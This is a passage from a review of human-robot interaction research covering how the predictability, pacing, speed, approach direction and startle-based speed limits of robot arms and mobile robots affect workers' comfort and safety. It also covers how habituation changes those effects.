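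People also rated the stopping arm as less predictable than the arm that ignored them, whose constant rhythm they could easily fit their own work around. This agrees with the idea that a slowing arm is unpleasant because it is hard to predict. Some participants also disliked the stopping arm because it got less done and they felt responsible for holding it up. Others found it controlled and safe. People who were most uncomfortable with the arm that ignored them tended to feel safest with the one that stopped. Koert and colleagues found no significant differences in average comfort and safety ratings across all participants, perhaps because these groups' ratings cancelled each other out.

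Path changes bothered very few people in Koert and colleagues' experiment, although participants in Tusseyeva and colleagues' study ranked a replanned path as less safe than a fixed one. One possible reason is that Koert and colleagues' arm stayed close to motions that a person had demonstrated and left them only to make room, so people could see why it moved. Speed may also have contributed, because Tusseyeva and colleagues' replanning arm was not only harder to predict but also took only 59% as long per cube as the fixed-path arm.

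Héraïz-Bekkis, Ganesh and colleagues, in *Robot Movement Uncertainty Determines Human Discomfort in Co-worker Scenarios*, separated unpredictability from speed and closeness. Once a second, participants slid a stylus from a starting point to a line on a table while a robot arm holding a padded stick moved back and forth beside them. In one pattern, the stick always reached the usual path of the person's hand. In the other two, it usually stopped short, by a distance that varied between movements. The regular pattern should have been the most uncomfortable if average closeness or speed caused discomfort, and the most variable pattern if the cause was uncertainty about how close the stick would come.

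| Robot's movement | Average gap at the closest point | Standard deviation of that gap | How far people moved their hand aside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular | 0 mm | 0 mm | 41 mm |
| Somewhat variable | 13 mm | 11.5 mm | 53 mm |
| Highly variable | 26 mm | 23 mm | 60 mm |

The 18 people in the analysis moved farther aside as the robot became less predictable, even though it was slower and farther away on average. The difference between the regular and highly variable patterns was statistically significant.

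The experiment shows convincingly that unpredictability affects how people move, but it gives weaker evidence that it affects how they feel. Ratings of anxiety did not differ significantly between the patterns and correlated only weakly with the hand movements (0.24). The researchers had also told people to avoid bumping into the robot, and someone who does not know how far a stick will reach has a good reason to leave extra room, whether or not they feel uneasy.

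### Who sets the pace

Gervasi and colleagues studied speed, distance and timing together at a realistic assembly station. A small arm placed two metal flanges on a base, one after the other, and 42 seated participants screwed each one down. In half the trials, the robot continued when the participant pressed a button, and in the other half it continued after 25 seconds, whether or not they were ready. The arm's joints turned at up to 30, 90 or 270 degrees per second, and its working area began either 30 or 40 cm from the person's chest. Everyone tried all 12 combinations.

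Without the button, people gave worse ratings on all seven questions, including those about safety, comfort and trust. At the lowest speed, people found the robot less helpful and the collaboration less natural, efficient and fluent than at either higher speed, and they got bored more easily. At the highest speed, they felt less safe and comfortable than at the lowest. The middle speed avoided most of these drawbacks, and its ratings did not differ significantly from those for the highest speed.

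The graphs also suggest that a faster arm feels less safe and less comfortable mainly when people cannot control its timing. This would help explain why speed matters in some experiments and hardly at all in others. However, Gervasi and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory and did not test it statistically.

The button let people control the robot's timing. Without it, the robot waited exactly 25 seconds every time, and people felt pressure and anxiety even though the timing was predictable. Those who finished early had to sit and wait. A steady rhythm may therefore not be enough if it doesn't suit the worker. The button also had a drawback, since some participants were glad to have one less thing to do without it. Gervasi and colleagues suggest a robot that recognises when the person has finished.

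Beschi and colleagues also conclude that people find a robot more cooperative when they set the pace themselves. However, they report in the text that 75% of people found the robot uncooperative when it ran on a fixed schedule, and in a table that everyone found it cooperative. The experiment by Gervasi and colleagues is much better evidence.

Distance hardly mattered at the assembly station. It affected only trust, which was slightly higher at 40 cm, and that weak effect may be chance, given how many measures were tested. But in the corridor experiments by Neggers and colleagues, an extra 10 cm made people noticeably more comfortable when a robot passed close by. The size of the arm could explain the difference, as Gervasi and colleagues suggest. Or people who have to reach into the arm's working area anyway may care less about a few centimetres. Judging by the graphs, closeness may still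 have caused slightly more discomfort at the assembly station when the arm moved at the highest speed.

### Handing over an object

During a handover, the person looks at the arm and wants it to come close. Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers*, studied how the object in the gripper changes the speed and distance people prefer. In a laboratory kitchen, 48 people stood facing an arm that hung from a ceiling rail. It approached with an empty gripper or with one of nine objects, from a sponge to a chef's knife, always with the handle towards the person. People used two sliders to set the speed (44 to 76 cm/s) and the stopping distance (0 to 120 cm, with 0 roughly at the breastbone), and repeated the approach until they were comfortable. They then pressed a button on the arm instead of taking the object.

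The objects came from an earlier survey, in which people had rated how dangerous each one seemed in the hands of a robot, on a scale from 0 to 100. With this danger rating as D, two straight lines describe the preferred settings:

speed in cm/s = 73.3 − 0.105 D

stopping distance in cm = 15.2 + 0.144 D

This gives 72.5 cm/s and 16 cm for the sponge, rated 7.4, and 65.9 cm/s and 25 cm for the chef's knife, rated 70.8. The most dangerous objects (scissors, carving fork and knife) differed significantly from the others in both speed and distance. Objects of medium danger, such as a bottle, differed from the safest ones only in speed. An empty gripper made people slightly more cautious than a sponge did, and several said the open fingers looked as if they were going to choke them.

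The lines account for 83% of the variation in speed and 77% in distance, but apparently only between the averages for the nine objects. Individuals agreed much less about how the danger groups rank, scoring 0.31 for speed and 0.20 for distance on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). A designer could use the formulas for a robot's initial settings, but would need to let each person adjust them.

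The change in speed is also small, at 9% slower for the knife than for the sponge. Another experiment, cited by Oechsner and colleagues, suggests that people notice a difference in an arm's speed only when it reaches about 25 to 30%. The slider's narrow range may have contributed to the small change. Legal limits capped the arm's speed at 76 cm/s, and many people chose speeds near that maximum for harmless objects, so they might have preferred a higher speed. The extra nine centimetres of distance, more than half of what people chose for the sponge, would be easier to notice.

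People chose both speed and distance, so the experiment cannot show how one affects the preference for the other. With dangerous objects, they chose a slower approach and a larger gap, and did not trade one for the other. They may still make that trade when one of the two is fixed. In a virtual-reality experiment that Oechsner and colleagues cite, people let a robot come closer when it moved more slowly.

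The speeds people prefer for handovers may not apply to an arm that works beside them. Oechsner and colleagues cite an assembly experiment in which people preferred a robot to place screws at 34 cm/s rather than 18 or 51 cm/s. The preferred speed was about half what people chose for handovers. The robots and tasks were different, and so was people's attention. In the kitchen, people had nothing to do except watch the arm arrive, and they had just set its speed themselves.

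## The side from which the robot comes

The corridor experiments produced one comfort rating for each distance, mostly from people who were walking and could see the robot ahead. When a worker is standing at a machine or sitting at a bench, a robot can approach from any side, including from behind.

### Passing a standing person

In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (Neggers et al., 2021), robots drove past people who stood still in a laboratory, passing in front of them, behind them, or on their left or right at 0.35 m/s. The humanoid robot Pepper passed 20 people at 50, 70 and 90 cm, and an industrial vehicle passed another 21 at 60, 80 and 100 cm. These distances are between centres, and the vehicle was about 20 cm wider than Pepper, so the gaps between edges were about the same for both robots. People could turn their heads but had to keep their shoulders straight.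 They rated their comfort on a seven-point scale after each of 24 passes.

| Where the robot passed | Mean comfort, Pepper | Mean comfort, industrial vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In front | 5.47 | 5.36 |
| On the right | 4.94 | 5.05 |
| On the left | 4.69 | 4.97 |
| Behind | 4.19 | 4.87 |

The side the robot came from accounted for 16% of the variation in the ratings of Pepper, but only 3% of the variation in those of the vehicle. Distance accounted for more with both robots (43% for Pepper and 27% for the vehicle).

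The comfort curve from the corridor experiment with Pepper can be used to estimate how much extra room would offset these differences. On that curve, Pepper's average rating in front corresponds to 68 cm and its rating behind to 49 cm, so people would want about 20 cm more room behind them than in front. For the vehicle, the same conversion gives about 8 cm. Both figures are approximate because the people in the corridor were walking.

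The extra room a robot needs behind a person also depends on how comfortable the designer wants people to be. Neggers and colleagues drew lines of equal comfort around the person. The line for a rating of 3.80 is nearly a circle, while the line for 5.55 bulges out at the back. With Pepper, comfort also rose more slowly with distance behind people than in other directions.

Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad got the opposite result in *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation* (2025). People wanted more distance from a remotely operated robot when it approached from the front than when it approached from behind. Whether they sat or stood made no difference. Of the 39 robot experiments that the same researchers reviewed in *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation* (2026), nine used Hall's circular zones and seven used an asymmetric shape. Studies of the distances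 between people also disagree. *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* describes results in which people kept about 1 m from another person in every direction. The 2026 review cites one older experiment that found more space in front and another that found more behind.

The robots in the Eindhoven experiment drove past people, whereas the robot in the 2025 experiment came up to them.

### Approaching a seated person

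Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire began testing approach directions in the mid-2000s. For *How May I Serve You?* (2006), Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues seated 54 people in a mock living room, 39 at a convention and 15 in a controlled follow-up. A wheeled robot brought each person a TV remote control from the front, the left and the right in turn, and stopped about half a metre away.

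Most people (80%) liked the front least, although the researchers had expected them to prefer it because they could watch the robot the whole time. The right was the most popular side, preferred by 59%, followed by the left with 28% and the front with 13%. Average comfort was 2.43 out of 5 for the front, 3.76 for the left and 4.15 for the right.

Some people called the frontal approach threatening or aggressive, or worried that the robot would run into them. In the follow-up, 8 of 15 thought the robot stopped too close when it came from the front, and nobody thought so when it came from either side. But the frontal approach was also awkward for the task, because if people had stretched out their legs, the robot's safety system stopped it at their feet and they had to lean forward to reach the remote control.

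*Methodological Issues in HRI* describes a larger experiment from the same university, with 42 people, in which the robot sometimes approached from behind. People seated at a table were most comfortable when the robot came from the front left (4.40 out of 5) or front right (4.35), and least comfortable when it came from behind. This experiment did not reproduce the preference for the right. *Robotic etiquette*, which reports on this series of trials, calls that preference weak and says a robot can ignore it when the front left is more convenient. Other researchers have still relied on it. In *On-The-Go Robot-to-Human Handovers with a Mobile Manipulator* (2022), the robot approached every seated participant from the right.

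Later results agree only in part. In *Proxemic Zones Differ between Humans and Mobile Robots* (Hantula, Ouellette and colleagues, 2023), people watched first-person videos of a robot or a human approaching and were more comfortable with a side approach in both cases. But in *Robot etiquette: how to approach a pair of people*, 30 people working in pairs liked frontal approaches and disliked those from behind. The task may explain some of this disagreement, because Koay, Walters and colleagues found that people preferred the front more often when a task required closer coordination with the robot.

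The closest to a recent retest is the 2025 experiment by Nahum and colleagues, in which each participant sat for half the trials, but the robot never approached from the left or right. The 2026 study by Gao and colleagues also used seated people, but the robot approached only from the front. The evidence that seated people prefer one side is therefore still mostly twenty years old.

### Sight, traffic habits and heading

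People may dislike a robot behind them because they cannot see it. Some participants in Eindhoven said they could hear the robot and feel the floor vibrate, but did not know where it was or where it was going. The ratings for passes on the left and right are better evidence. At the same side and distance, people were more comfortable when Pepper started in front of them and moved behind them than when it did the reverse. They could see it for about half of its path either way, so the difference seems to come from seeing the robot as it arrives. The effect was small, and it was not statistically significant with the industrial vehicle.

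These people also had nothing to do except pay attention to the robot. Neggers and colleagues point out that a busy person might not notice a robot behind them and might be startled by one that suddenly appears in front.

Traffic habits have less support as an explanation. People in the Netherlands keep right, yet neither robot in the standing experiment produced a clear difference between left and right. The Hertfordshire preference for the right fits British traffic, in which oncoming vehicles pass on the right, but it fits equally well with people wanting to take the remote control in their right hand, the reason some participants gave. Dautenhahn and colleagues found no link with handedness, but only three participants were left-handed, so they were unlikely to detect one. Repeating the experiment with many left-handers, or in a country that drives on the right, would distinguish between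 the two explanations. None of the 39 experiments that Nahum and colleagues reviewed measured the effect of culture.

People in Eindhoven were most comfortable with a robot that crossed in front of them, while seated people in Hertfordshire were least comfortable with one that drove up to them from the front. A robot is about equally visible in both cases, so its heading can explain this difference better than its visibility can. The comparison is only suggestive, because posture, task and robot also differed.

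In the Hertfordshire trials, people found a frontal approach more acceptable when they stood in the open than when they sat in the open or stood with their back to a wall. At the wall, they rated their comfort at 3.33 for an approach from the front, 4.05 from the front left and 4.19 from the front right. They could see the robot equally well in the open and at the wall, so a direct approach is probably more unpleasant when people can't step back. Different people took part in the open and wall trials, but the same people compared standing and sitting in the open.

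Experiments on crossing paths also suggest that direction of travel matters. *Comfortable Crossing Strategies for Robots* (2024) reports that people were most comfortable when the robot kept to a straight path or stopped, and concludes that predictability affects comfort more than distance does. *Humans and robots need to learn to understand each other*, Eindhoven University of Technology's summary of Neggers' doctoral research, adds that people prefer a robot that drives away from them.

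Sight and heading probably both contribute, but neither explains the 2025 result. That robot approached people from both directions, and they wanted more distance on the side where they could see it. Eye contact might be the reason. Some psychologists think that people offset the intimacy of eye contact by standing farther apart, and one complaint about the frontal approach in Hertfordshire was that the robot was always looking at the person. Or people may misjudge the distance of a robot they cannot see. An experiment could test sight and heading separately by letting people watch the space behind them on a screen while a robot either approached or drove away.

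### Robot arms

Researchers have rarely varied the side from which a robot arm comes. The most detailed evidence is from arms that people wear. In *SRL Proxemics* (Zhou, Takashita and colleagues, 2026), 18 people wore two robot arms on their backs, and a concealed operator moved the arms with a rod. While the arms handed them cups and sorted packages, the participants described where each arm should and should not go.

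Seventeen of the 18 participants wanted the robot arm to stay about an arm's length from their head and face. Many were especially uneasy when it pointed at them from directly in front of their eyes. They preferred it to approach from the side along a curve, which gave them more warning. Half objected when the base of the robot arm moved to the front or across the middle of the body. Fourteen wanted about an arm's length of room behind their back, and some liked a soft motor hum because it let them follow the robot arm without turning round.

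Zhou and colleagues also measured skin conductance, which rose more when a robot arm entered the space near the body than when it handed something over, held an object steady or withdrew. The difference between entering and withdrawing fits the idea that people react to a robot heading towards them. But entry usually came first in a sequence, so surprise may explain some of the response.

These results may not apply to an arm on a bench. A worn arm starts behind the wearer's shoulders and moves with them, and the wearer can feel its weight. The counts also come from interviews, so they show what people asked for, not how comfortable they were at measured distances.

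Height matters too, because an arm can pass at the level of the face or the waist. *Beyond the Plane* (2025) presents a three-dimensional model in which discomfort is highest near the head and lowest around the legs, and recommends keeping arms and tools low. Zhou and colleagues' participants also felt the most discomfort near the head, but some wanted extra room around their legs while standing.

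In handovers, the side people prefer seems to depend on which hand takes the object. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), 30 people each adjusted a robot arm's handovers over about 40 repetitions. Twenty-two kept the object in the centre, and the other eight all moved it towards their dominant hand. If those eight had chosen sides at random, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. However, the result is evidence about handedness only if some of the eight were left-handed, since right-handers might prefer the right for other reasons.

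An arm that helps with the work itself may belong on the person's non-dominant side. Eleven of Zhou and colleagues' participants gave supporting jobs to the arm on that side, where it stayed clear of the hand doing the precise work. For a right-handed worker at the bench, the robot would then hand over parts in the centre or slightly to the right, and hold the housing steady from the left.

No study seems to have compared an arm that crosses in front of a seated worker's chest with one that comes from behind the shoulder, at the same speed and separation distance, while the worker is busy. This would be the most useful experiment for a workbench.

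### A planner that leaves more room behind

Suppose a mobile robot is crossing an open floor in a straight line. A person stands side-on to that line, which runs x cm behind the centre of their body. The planner stores a minimum distance f in front of people and b behind them, both between centres. To pass in front, the robot has to shift its line by f + x, and to pass behind, by b − x. If it always makes the smaller shift, it passes in front whenever

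x < (b − f) / 2

The following table compares three planners when the line runs 5 cm behind the person's centre:

| Minimum in front | Minimum behind | Shift to pass in front | Shift to pass behind | Chosen path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 cm | 80 cm | 85 cm | 75 cm | Behind, at 80 cm |
| 70 cm | 90 cm | 75 cm | 85 cm | In front, at 70 cm |
| 100 cm | 50 cm | 105 cm | 45 cm | Behind, at 50 cm |

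The second planner uses the 20 cm difference estimated for Pepper. If the line runs less than 10 cm behind the person's centre, this planner sends the robot in front of the person, where people in Eindhoven were most comfortable. If the line runs farther back, the robot still passes behind, and the larger minimum distance keeps it 10 cm farther away than the first planner would.

The third planner uses the ratio from *SAP-CoPE* (2025), which treats the personal space in front of someone as twice as large as the space behind. *SAP-CoPE* itself uses a gradually rising cost rather than a fixed minimum distance. With these numbers, the robot goes behind the person even if its path would otherwise cross up to 25 cm in front of their centre. It then passes at the shortest distance tested with Pepper, on the side where average comfort was lowest.

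Near the switching point, a small step by the person can reverse the choice of side. A robot that replans continually might then swerve from side to side, which the crossing experiments suggest people would dislike. The planner should therefore keep to its chosen side unless safety requires a change.

A robot cannot pass in front of a worker who faces a bench against a wall. If it had to stay at least 90 cm away when passing behind, Pepper, which is 48 cm wide, would need 1.14 m of free floor behind the centre of the worker's body. In a narrower aisle it would have to wait or take another route. The planner that Dautenhahn and colleagues describe avoids this problem by forbidding only positions occupied by people or obstacles. It gives every other position a penalty and looks for the path with the lowest penalty. The penalty is higher if the position is close to the person, if the person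 would have to turn their head to see the robot, or if an obstacle hides the robot until it is near. For an urgent delivery, the programmer can reduce the weight on visibility so that the robot passes behind the worker more readily.

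## Startle reactions, and how they vary with the person and with experience

When a startled worker flinches, the speed of the hand can add to the robot's. If a gripper is moving at 0.2 m/s, slow enough that a bump would not hurt, and the worker's hand jerks towards it at 1 m/s, the two meet at 1.2 m/s, six times the speed the programmer planned for. With the same moving mass, the collision has 36 times the energy.

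Speed and separation monitoring removes part of this risk because it allows for sudden movement. In the bench experiment by Tusseyeva and colleagues, the software was set for a person moving at up to 2 m/s and a robot reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The arm therefore had to stand still within about 20 cm of a person, and at 25 cm it could move at only 9 cm/s. A worker who flinched would hit an arm that was stationary or nearly so. Startle matters more with an arm that is allowed to touch people within limits on force and pressure, because it can keep moving at these distances.

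### From startle frequency to a speed limit

Kirschner and colleagues developed the Expectable Motion Unit, software that slows a robot arm near people to keep startle reactions rare. To find out how slowly the arm needed to move, they had 29 people work at a tablet while a robot approached at various speeds and stopped between 0 and 25 cm away. The tablet task held people's attention, as assembly work does. Coders then checked the video recordings for signs of startle or surprise.

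The researchers sorted the approaches into a table by speed and distance and worked out how often people startled in each cell. They set a ceiling of 15%. At each distance, the fastest speed that keeps the startle frequency under the ceiling becomes the limit. The speeds they later tested fit a straight line:

v = 0.03 + 1.5 d

Here v is the highest permitted speed in metres per second and d is the distance in metres. The limit is 0.18 m/s at 10 cm, 0.33 m/s at 20 cm and about 0.41 m/s at 25 cm, the edge of the range in the experiment. An arm moving at the limit takes 0.54 seconds to get from 25 cm to 10 cm, compared with 0.37 seconds if it kept its initial speed. The limit adds only 0.17 seconds over that distance, but the last 10 cm would take another 1.2 seconds.

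The 15% ceiling is a choice, and the data do not show that it is safe. At the bench, where the arm passes every half minute, a worker who startled at 15% of passes would do so 18 times an hour, which would be unacceptable. The ceiling makes more sense for people who meet the robot occasionally, or if startle fades with repetition. The table also rests on small numbers. Even if all 29 people had contributed one approach to every cell, four startles (13.8%) would put a cell below the ceiling and five (17.2%) would put it above, so one startle could change the limit.

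The startle limit also applies only to people who are busy. Oechsner and colleagues' participants were watching the arm, and they chose about 0.73 m/s for a sponge that stopped 16 cm away, where the startle limit is 0.27 m/s. The two speeds are not strictly comparable because the arm in the kitchen had to brake before it stopped, but the gap suggests that a limit for distracted people would make a handover needlessly slow.

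### The lowest of three speeds

A motion that startles nobody can still injure someone, so the Expectable Motion Unit does not replace a limit based on injury. At every moment, the software of Kirschner and colleagues compares three speeds and uses the lowest:

v = min(v_desired, v_injury, v_startle)

The desired speed is what the task calls for. The injury-based speed is the fastest at which a collision would stay within the accepted risk of injury, given what the robot is made of and what it is carrying. The following example uses invented values for both, together with the startle limit from the formula. All speeds are in metres per second:

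| Situation | Desired | Injury-based | Startle-based | Speed used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blunt gripper, 25 cm away | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Blunt gripper, 10 cm away | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Sharp part in gripper, 10 cm away | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Slow task, blunt gripper, 10 cm away | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The startle limit determines the arm's speed with the blunt gripper only when the arm is close to someone. It has no effect at 10 cm with the sharp part, because the arm must already move more slowly to avoid cutting someone. A worker's learned preferences can affect the desired speed but cannot raise either limit.

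### How well the limit worked

Kirschner and colleagues tested the limit on 11 people and report that it worked in five of six cases. It failed at the closest point, where coders apparently differed, classing between 25% and 50% of reactions as startled. One coder also recorded 19% at 5 cm, which is above the ceiling. Neither 25% nor 50% is a possible share of 11 people, so the percentages are presumably shares of approaches, or exclude some recordings.

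The formula allows only 3 cm/s at zero distance, so slowing the arm further would probably not have helped much. Someone who looks up from a tablet and finds a robot almost touching them may startle even if it approached slowly. A minimum distance or a warning may work better than a lower speed for the last few centimetres.

The people who wore robot arms in the study by Zhou and colleagues widely preferred the arm to pause briefly before it entered a sensitive area, such as the space in front of the face. One said that a short stop helped them brace. They also wanted the whole arm to move visibly, starting from the upper arm, so that they could feel it coming. But they did not want it to be slow throughout. One participant said that "creeping makes me nervous", and another did not know what the arm was waiting for when it hovered too long. These remarks suggest that the Expectable Motion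 Unit may make some people nervous, because it makes an arm creep where it is closest to them.

Eleven people are also too few to confirm that the limit works at the other distances. Even if the true startle frequency at 15 cm were 24%, well above the ceiling, there would be a 5% chance that none of 11 people startled when each met the robot once. To be 95% confident that the frequency is below 15%, the researchers would need 19 people with no startles, or 30 people with only one startle among them. Repeated approaches to the same person add less information than approaches to new people.

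A later experiment, *Influence of robot motion and human factors on users' perceived safety* (Nertinger, Kirschner and colleagues, 2023), adds some support. It compared 29 people who met the approaching robot without the limit and 15 who met it with the limit. With the limit on, the robot's motion had less influence on how safe people felt. Some of this reduction is unavoidable, because the limit removes the fastest close approaches, leaving less variation for people to react to.

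### Differences between people

An average startle frequency of 15% can describe two different groups. Everyone might startle at about one approach in seven, or 15% of people might startle every time and the rest never. In the second group, a limit based on the average would be too strict for most workers and would fail to protect those who startle every time.

Nertinger and colleagues looked for characteristics that might identify such people. They found no significant effect of sociodemographic factors, which usually include age and gender, and take this as a sign that one limit can serve many users. But if 29 people are split into two equal groups, a comparison reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could miss moderate effects of age. Tusseyeva and colleagues likewise found that previous experience with robots had no effect on how safe their 48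 participants felt.

People do differ, even if their age or background does not predict how. *Integrating Perceptions* describes a simulated rescue in which a mobile robot carried 31 people while 30 bystanders watched. The researchers gave each person their own safety index:

S = x^ρ

x depends on the robot's distance and stopping distance. For a stationary robot, it rises from 0 at 0.46 m to 1 at 3.7 m. The exponent ρ, fitted to each person's ratings, determines how quickly the index falls as the robot approaches. It averaged 0.29 for the people the robot carried and 0.97 for the bystanders, and was 2.87 for the most cautious bystander. When x is 0.5, these exponents give index values of 0.82, 0.51 and 0.14. In this model, a robot at the same distance and speed can therefore seem fairly safe to one person and quite unsafe to another.

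A low exponent does not mean that a person feels safer overall. The people waiting for transport rated their safety lower than the bystanders did (3.85 versus 4.29 out of 5), but the robot had to come right up to them.

The researchers also used a clustering program to group people by their average index, and concluded that people fall into a few distinct types. The evidence for types is weak, since some clusters had only two or three members and such programs often divide a continuous range into groups. A robot could still start with a few rough profiles and adjust them as it learns about the person. The researchers report that relaxed people had higher index values. This is little evidence about lasting attitudes, because people gave their relaxation and safety ratings right after each trial and the researchers had fitted the index to the safety ratings.

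Assumptions about who will fear a robot can be wrong. In *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, Drolshagen, Pfingsthorn and colleagues (2021) placed a robot arm at five different distances from workers with disabilities and saw no fear or discomfort at any of them. Some workers accepted the short distances better than the long ones. Before the study, some robot developers had assumed that these workers would find a nearby arm hard to accept, because they were thought to be more sensitive to sudden movements and noise. The developers based this on personal estimates, not experiments. The study relied on observers because the usual questionnaires did not suit this group, and observers can miss discomfort that people do not show.

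### Getting used to a robot

Experience during an experiment affects people's reactions more clearly than any characteristic they bring to it. Nertinger and colleagues found that people habituated strongly, reacting less as the encounters continued. They recommend that a robot be "highly defensive" when someone without experience first meets it. Each person in Kirschner and colleagues' startle table presumably met the robot many times, so the table's averages mix first approaches with later ones. If people startle most at the first approach, more than 15% of newcomers will startle under a limit that keeps the average at 15%.

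People seem to get used to a robot mostly in the first few minutes. Tusseyeva and colleagues' participants felt clearly safer with the second motion they met than with the first, but rated a later motion only 0.03 points higher than the second. General experience with robots made no difference in that experiment, but a few minutes with this particular arm did. People may therefore be getting used to one robot and its pattern of movement, so a worker who is relaxed beside one arm might still startle beside another.

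Part of the early unease may come from being in a study rather than from the robot. Drolshagen and colleagues let the workers get used to being observed before the arm worked with them. The workers needed about 20 minutes to settle into the situation, but accepted the robot immediately. Without such a phase, experimenters can mistake nervousness about being in a study for nervousness about the robot.

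Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, followed 40 students with no experience of physical robots through 12 rounds of a task, which took about 20 minutes in all. The students screwed nuts onto bolts while a robot arm across the table removed blocks. In half the groups, the arm worked mostly inside the area where the students moved their hands, and in the other half it worked mostly outside that area. The arm's average speed was 0.10 m/s for half the students and 0.19 m/s for the rest.

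Students whose work area overlapped more with the arm's were less comfortable, and their comfort varied more between rounds. Speed had no detectable effect, perhaps partly because both arms were slow. By the formula of Kirschner and colleagues, an arm moving at 0.10 m/s exceeds the startle limit only when it is less than 5 cm from a person, and one moving at 0.19 m/s only when it is closer than about 11 cm.

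Students paused most in the early rounds and later moved more at the same time as the robot. Howell and colleagues take this as a sign of habituation, but practice at the task could have had the same effect. Comfort ratings mostly stayed the same from one round to the next. The researchers describe this as gradual habituation, but it is equally compatible with no change in comfort.

Slow movement may not always reassure beginners. Some students worked with an arm that first lined up with the column of its target block to show where it was heading. In the early rounds, they paused considerably more when this arm was slow than when it was fast. Howell and colleagues suspect that the slow version confused people and made them stop to work out what it was doing.

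The ratings in *Integrating Perceptions* suggest that the people the robot carried felt safer with repetition, although the paper concludes that repetition can make people feel less safe. Between the first and second trial of each kind, their ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5, while their average safety index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers describe fitting one exponent per person. If they used the same exponent for both trials, the index could change only because the robot's measured distance or speed changed, so the ratings are the better guide to how people felt. Bystanders' ratings barely changed (4.29 and 4.30).

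Longer studies are rare. In *Living with Robots* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2007), 12 people spent eight sessions of about an hour each with a wheeled robot over five weeks. They pressed a button when it had come close enough. The average distance was 56.5 cm in the first week, 57.0 cm in the second and 51.4 cm in the fifth. The drop of about 5 cm was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066), and because the study had no comparison group, the drop could have causes other than people getting used to the robot.

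The direction of approach also seemed to matter less over time. In the first week, 33 people stopped the robot at 58.3 cm when it came from the front and at 55.2 cm when it came from the front and to one side. By the fifth week, the 12 who stayed on let it come slightly closer from the front than from the angle. With so few people this reversal may be chance, but it may also mean that the dislike of frontal approaches in the Hertfordshire experiments was partly a reaction to an unfamiliar robot. Even when people were used to the robot, they seemed to prefer it to act less on its own when something unexpected happened.

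A training course might speed up habituation, but people who repeat an experiment after a course have also had more practice with the robot. *The influence of an interactive user training on perceived safety in HRI* (Exeler, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate the two effects by comparing 16 people who had half an hour of interactive training with 14 who had no robot-specific training. Habituation significantly affected how safe people felt, but the training did not. With groups this small, the study could detect only a large benefit, and a course could reduce flinching without changing how safe people say they feel.

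### Does familiarity lower the real risk?

Workers who get used to a robot arm stop flinching at it, which makes them more comfortable and lowers the risk that they will jerk into its path. But the arm itself is just as dangerous, and they may now watch it less and reach closer to it.

The best evidence for this second effect comes from a study of construction machines. Kim, Anderson and Ahn (2021), in *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment*, had 32 students sweep a virtual road with a real broom while a sweeping machine repeatedly drove up behind them, beeping. An eye tracker recorded when they looked round. The longer they worked, the closer they let the machine come before looking, and over ten minutes this distance shrank by about a quarter of each person's own range. Many said afterwards that the machines had seemed to be moving normally and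 posed no threat.

If a student ignored the sweeping machine more than 11 times, it drove into them unless they got out of the way. A truck also reversed into their lane after about 15 minutes. In the first session, 24 students had a simulated accident. A week later, those students checked the machine on 70% of its approaches, up from 38%. The eight who had avoided an accident checked it on 78%, up from 71%.

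This suggests that a frightening but harmless experience can restore attention, at least for a week. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the accident group was mostly people who had checked unusually rarely, and such people tend to move back towards the average anyway. In the second session, 10 of the 24 had another accident, compared with 6 of the other 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

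Warning sounds also lose their effect with repetition. *Immersive Tech on the Alert*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, reports that measurements of construction workers' brain activity showed them paying less attention to alarms they heard repeatedly, even though they still heard them. A robot that beeps every time it passes may therefore help newcomers more than people who work beside it every day.

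OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns in its technical manual that too much familiarity with robots leads workers to put themselves in dangerous positions. It calls this "over familiarity" the most common problem among human errors in programming, integrating, troubleshooting and maintaining robots. OSHA gives no figures, and it is describing workers who enter a robot's reach to set it up or repair it, not people who share a bench with a cobot.

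Experience and training can fail to protect someone, as a death in 1984 shows. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), a warning from the US research institute for workplace safety, describes an operator with 15 years' experience in die-casting who had completed a week-long robotics course three weeks earlier. Despite warnings from fellow workers, he went past a safety rail while the robot was running, apparently to clear scrap metal, and the robot's rear end pinned him against a steel pole. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports that many considered him among the most skilled of about 66 operators at working with the plant's two robots.

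NIOSH advises close supervision because experienced workers may become complacent, but complacency is only one possible explanation for this death. The operator apparently believed the area behind the robot was safe, so he may have misunderstood the danger rather than grown used to it.

No study seems to have measured startle, attention and closeness together as people become used to an arm at a bench, so it is unclear whether familiarity lowers the total risk there. The answer probably depends on how often the arm does something unusual. Kim and colleagues note that people who have stopped responding to a familiar stimulus can start responding again when a new one appears. OSHA points out that complex robot programs often include rare movements, which may surprise workers. Howell and colleagues never changed the arm's behaviour suddenly, and they suggest studying sudden changes in future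 work.

Until someone runs that experiment, a cautious programmer could relax the startle limit as a worker gains experience but keep the injury-based limit unchanged. After a program change, or before a rare movement, the arm would return to the startle limit it used on the worker's first day.

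## Learning preferences from demonstrations and corrections

Limits based on averages, such as the startle limit, give a robot a reasonable way to behave on a worker's first day. After that, the robot should adapt to the particular worker. Asking the worker for the right settings doesn't help much, because nobody knows how much a reward function should penalise each centimetre of closeness. But most people can take hold of the robot's arm and move it the way they would like it to go.

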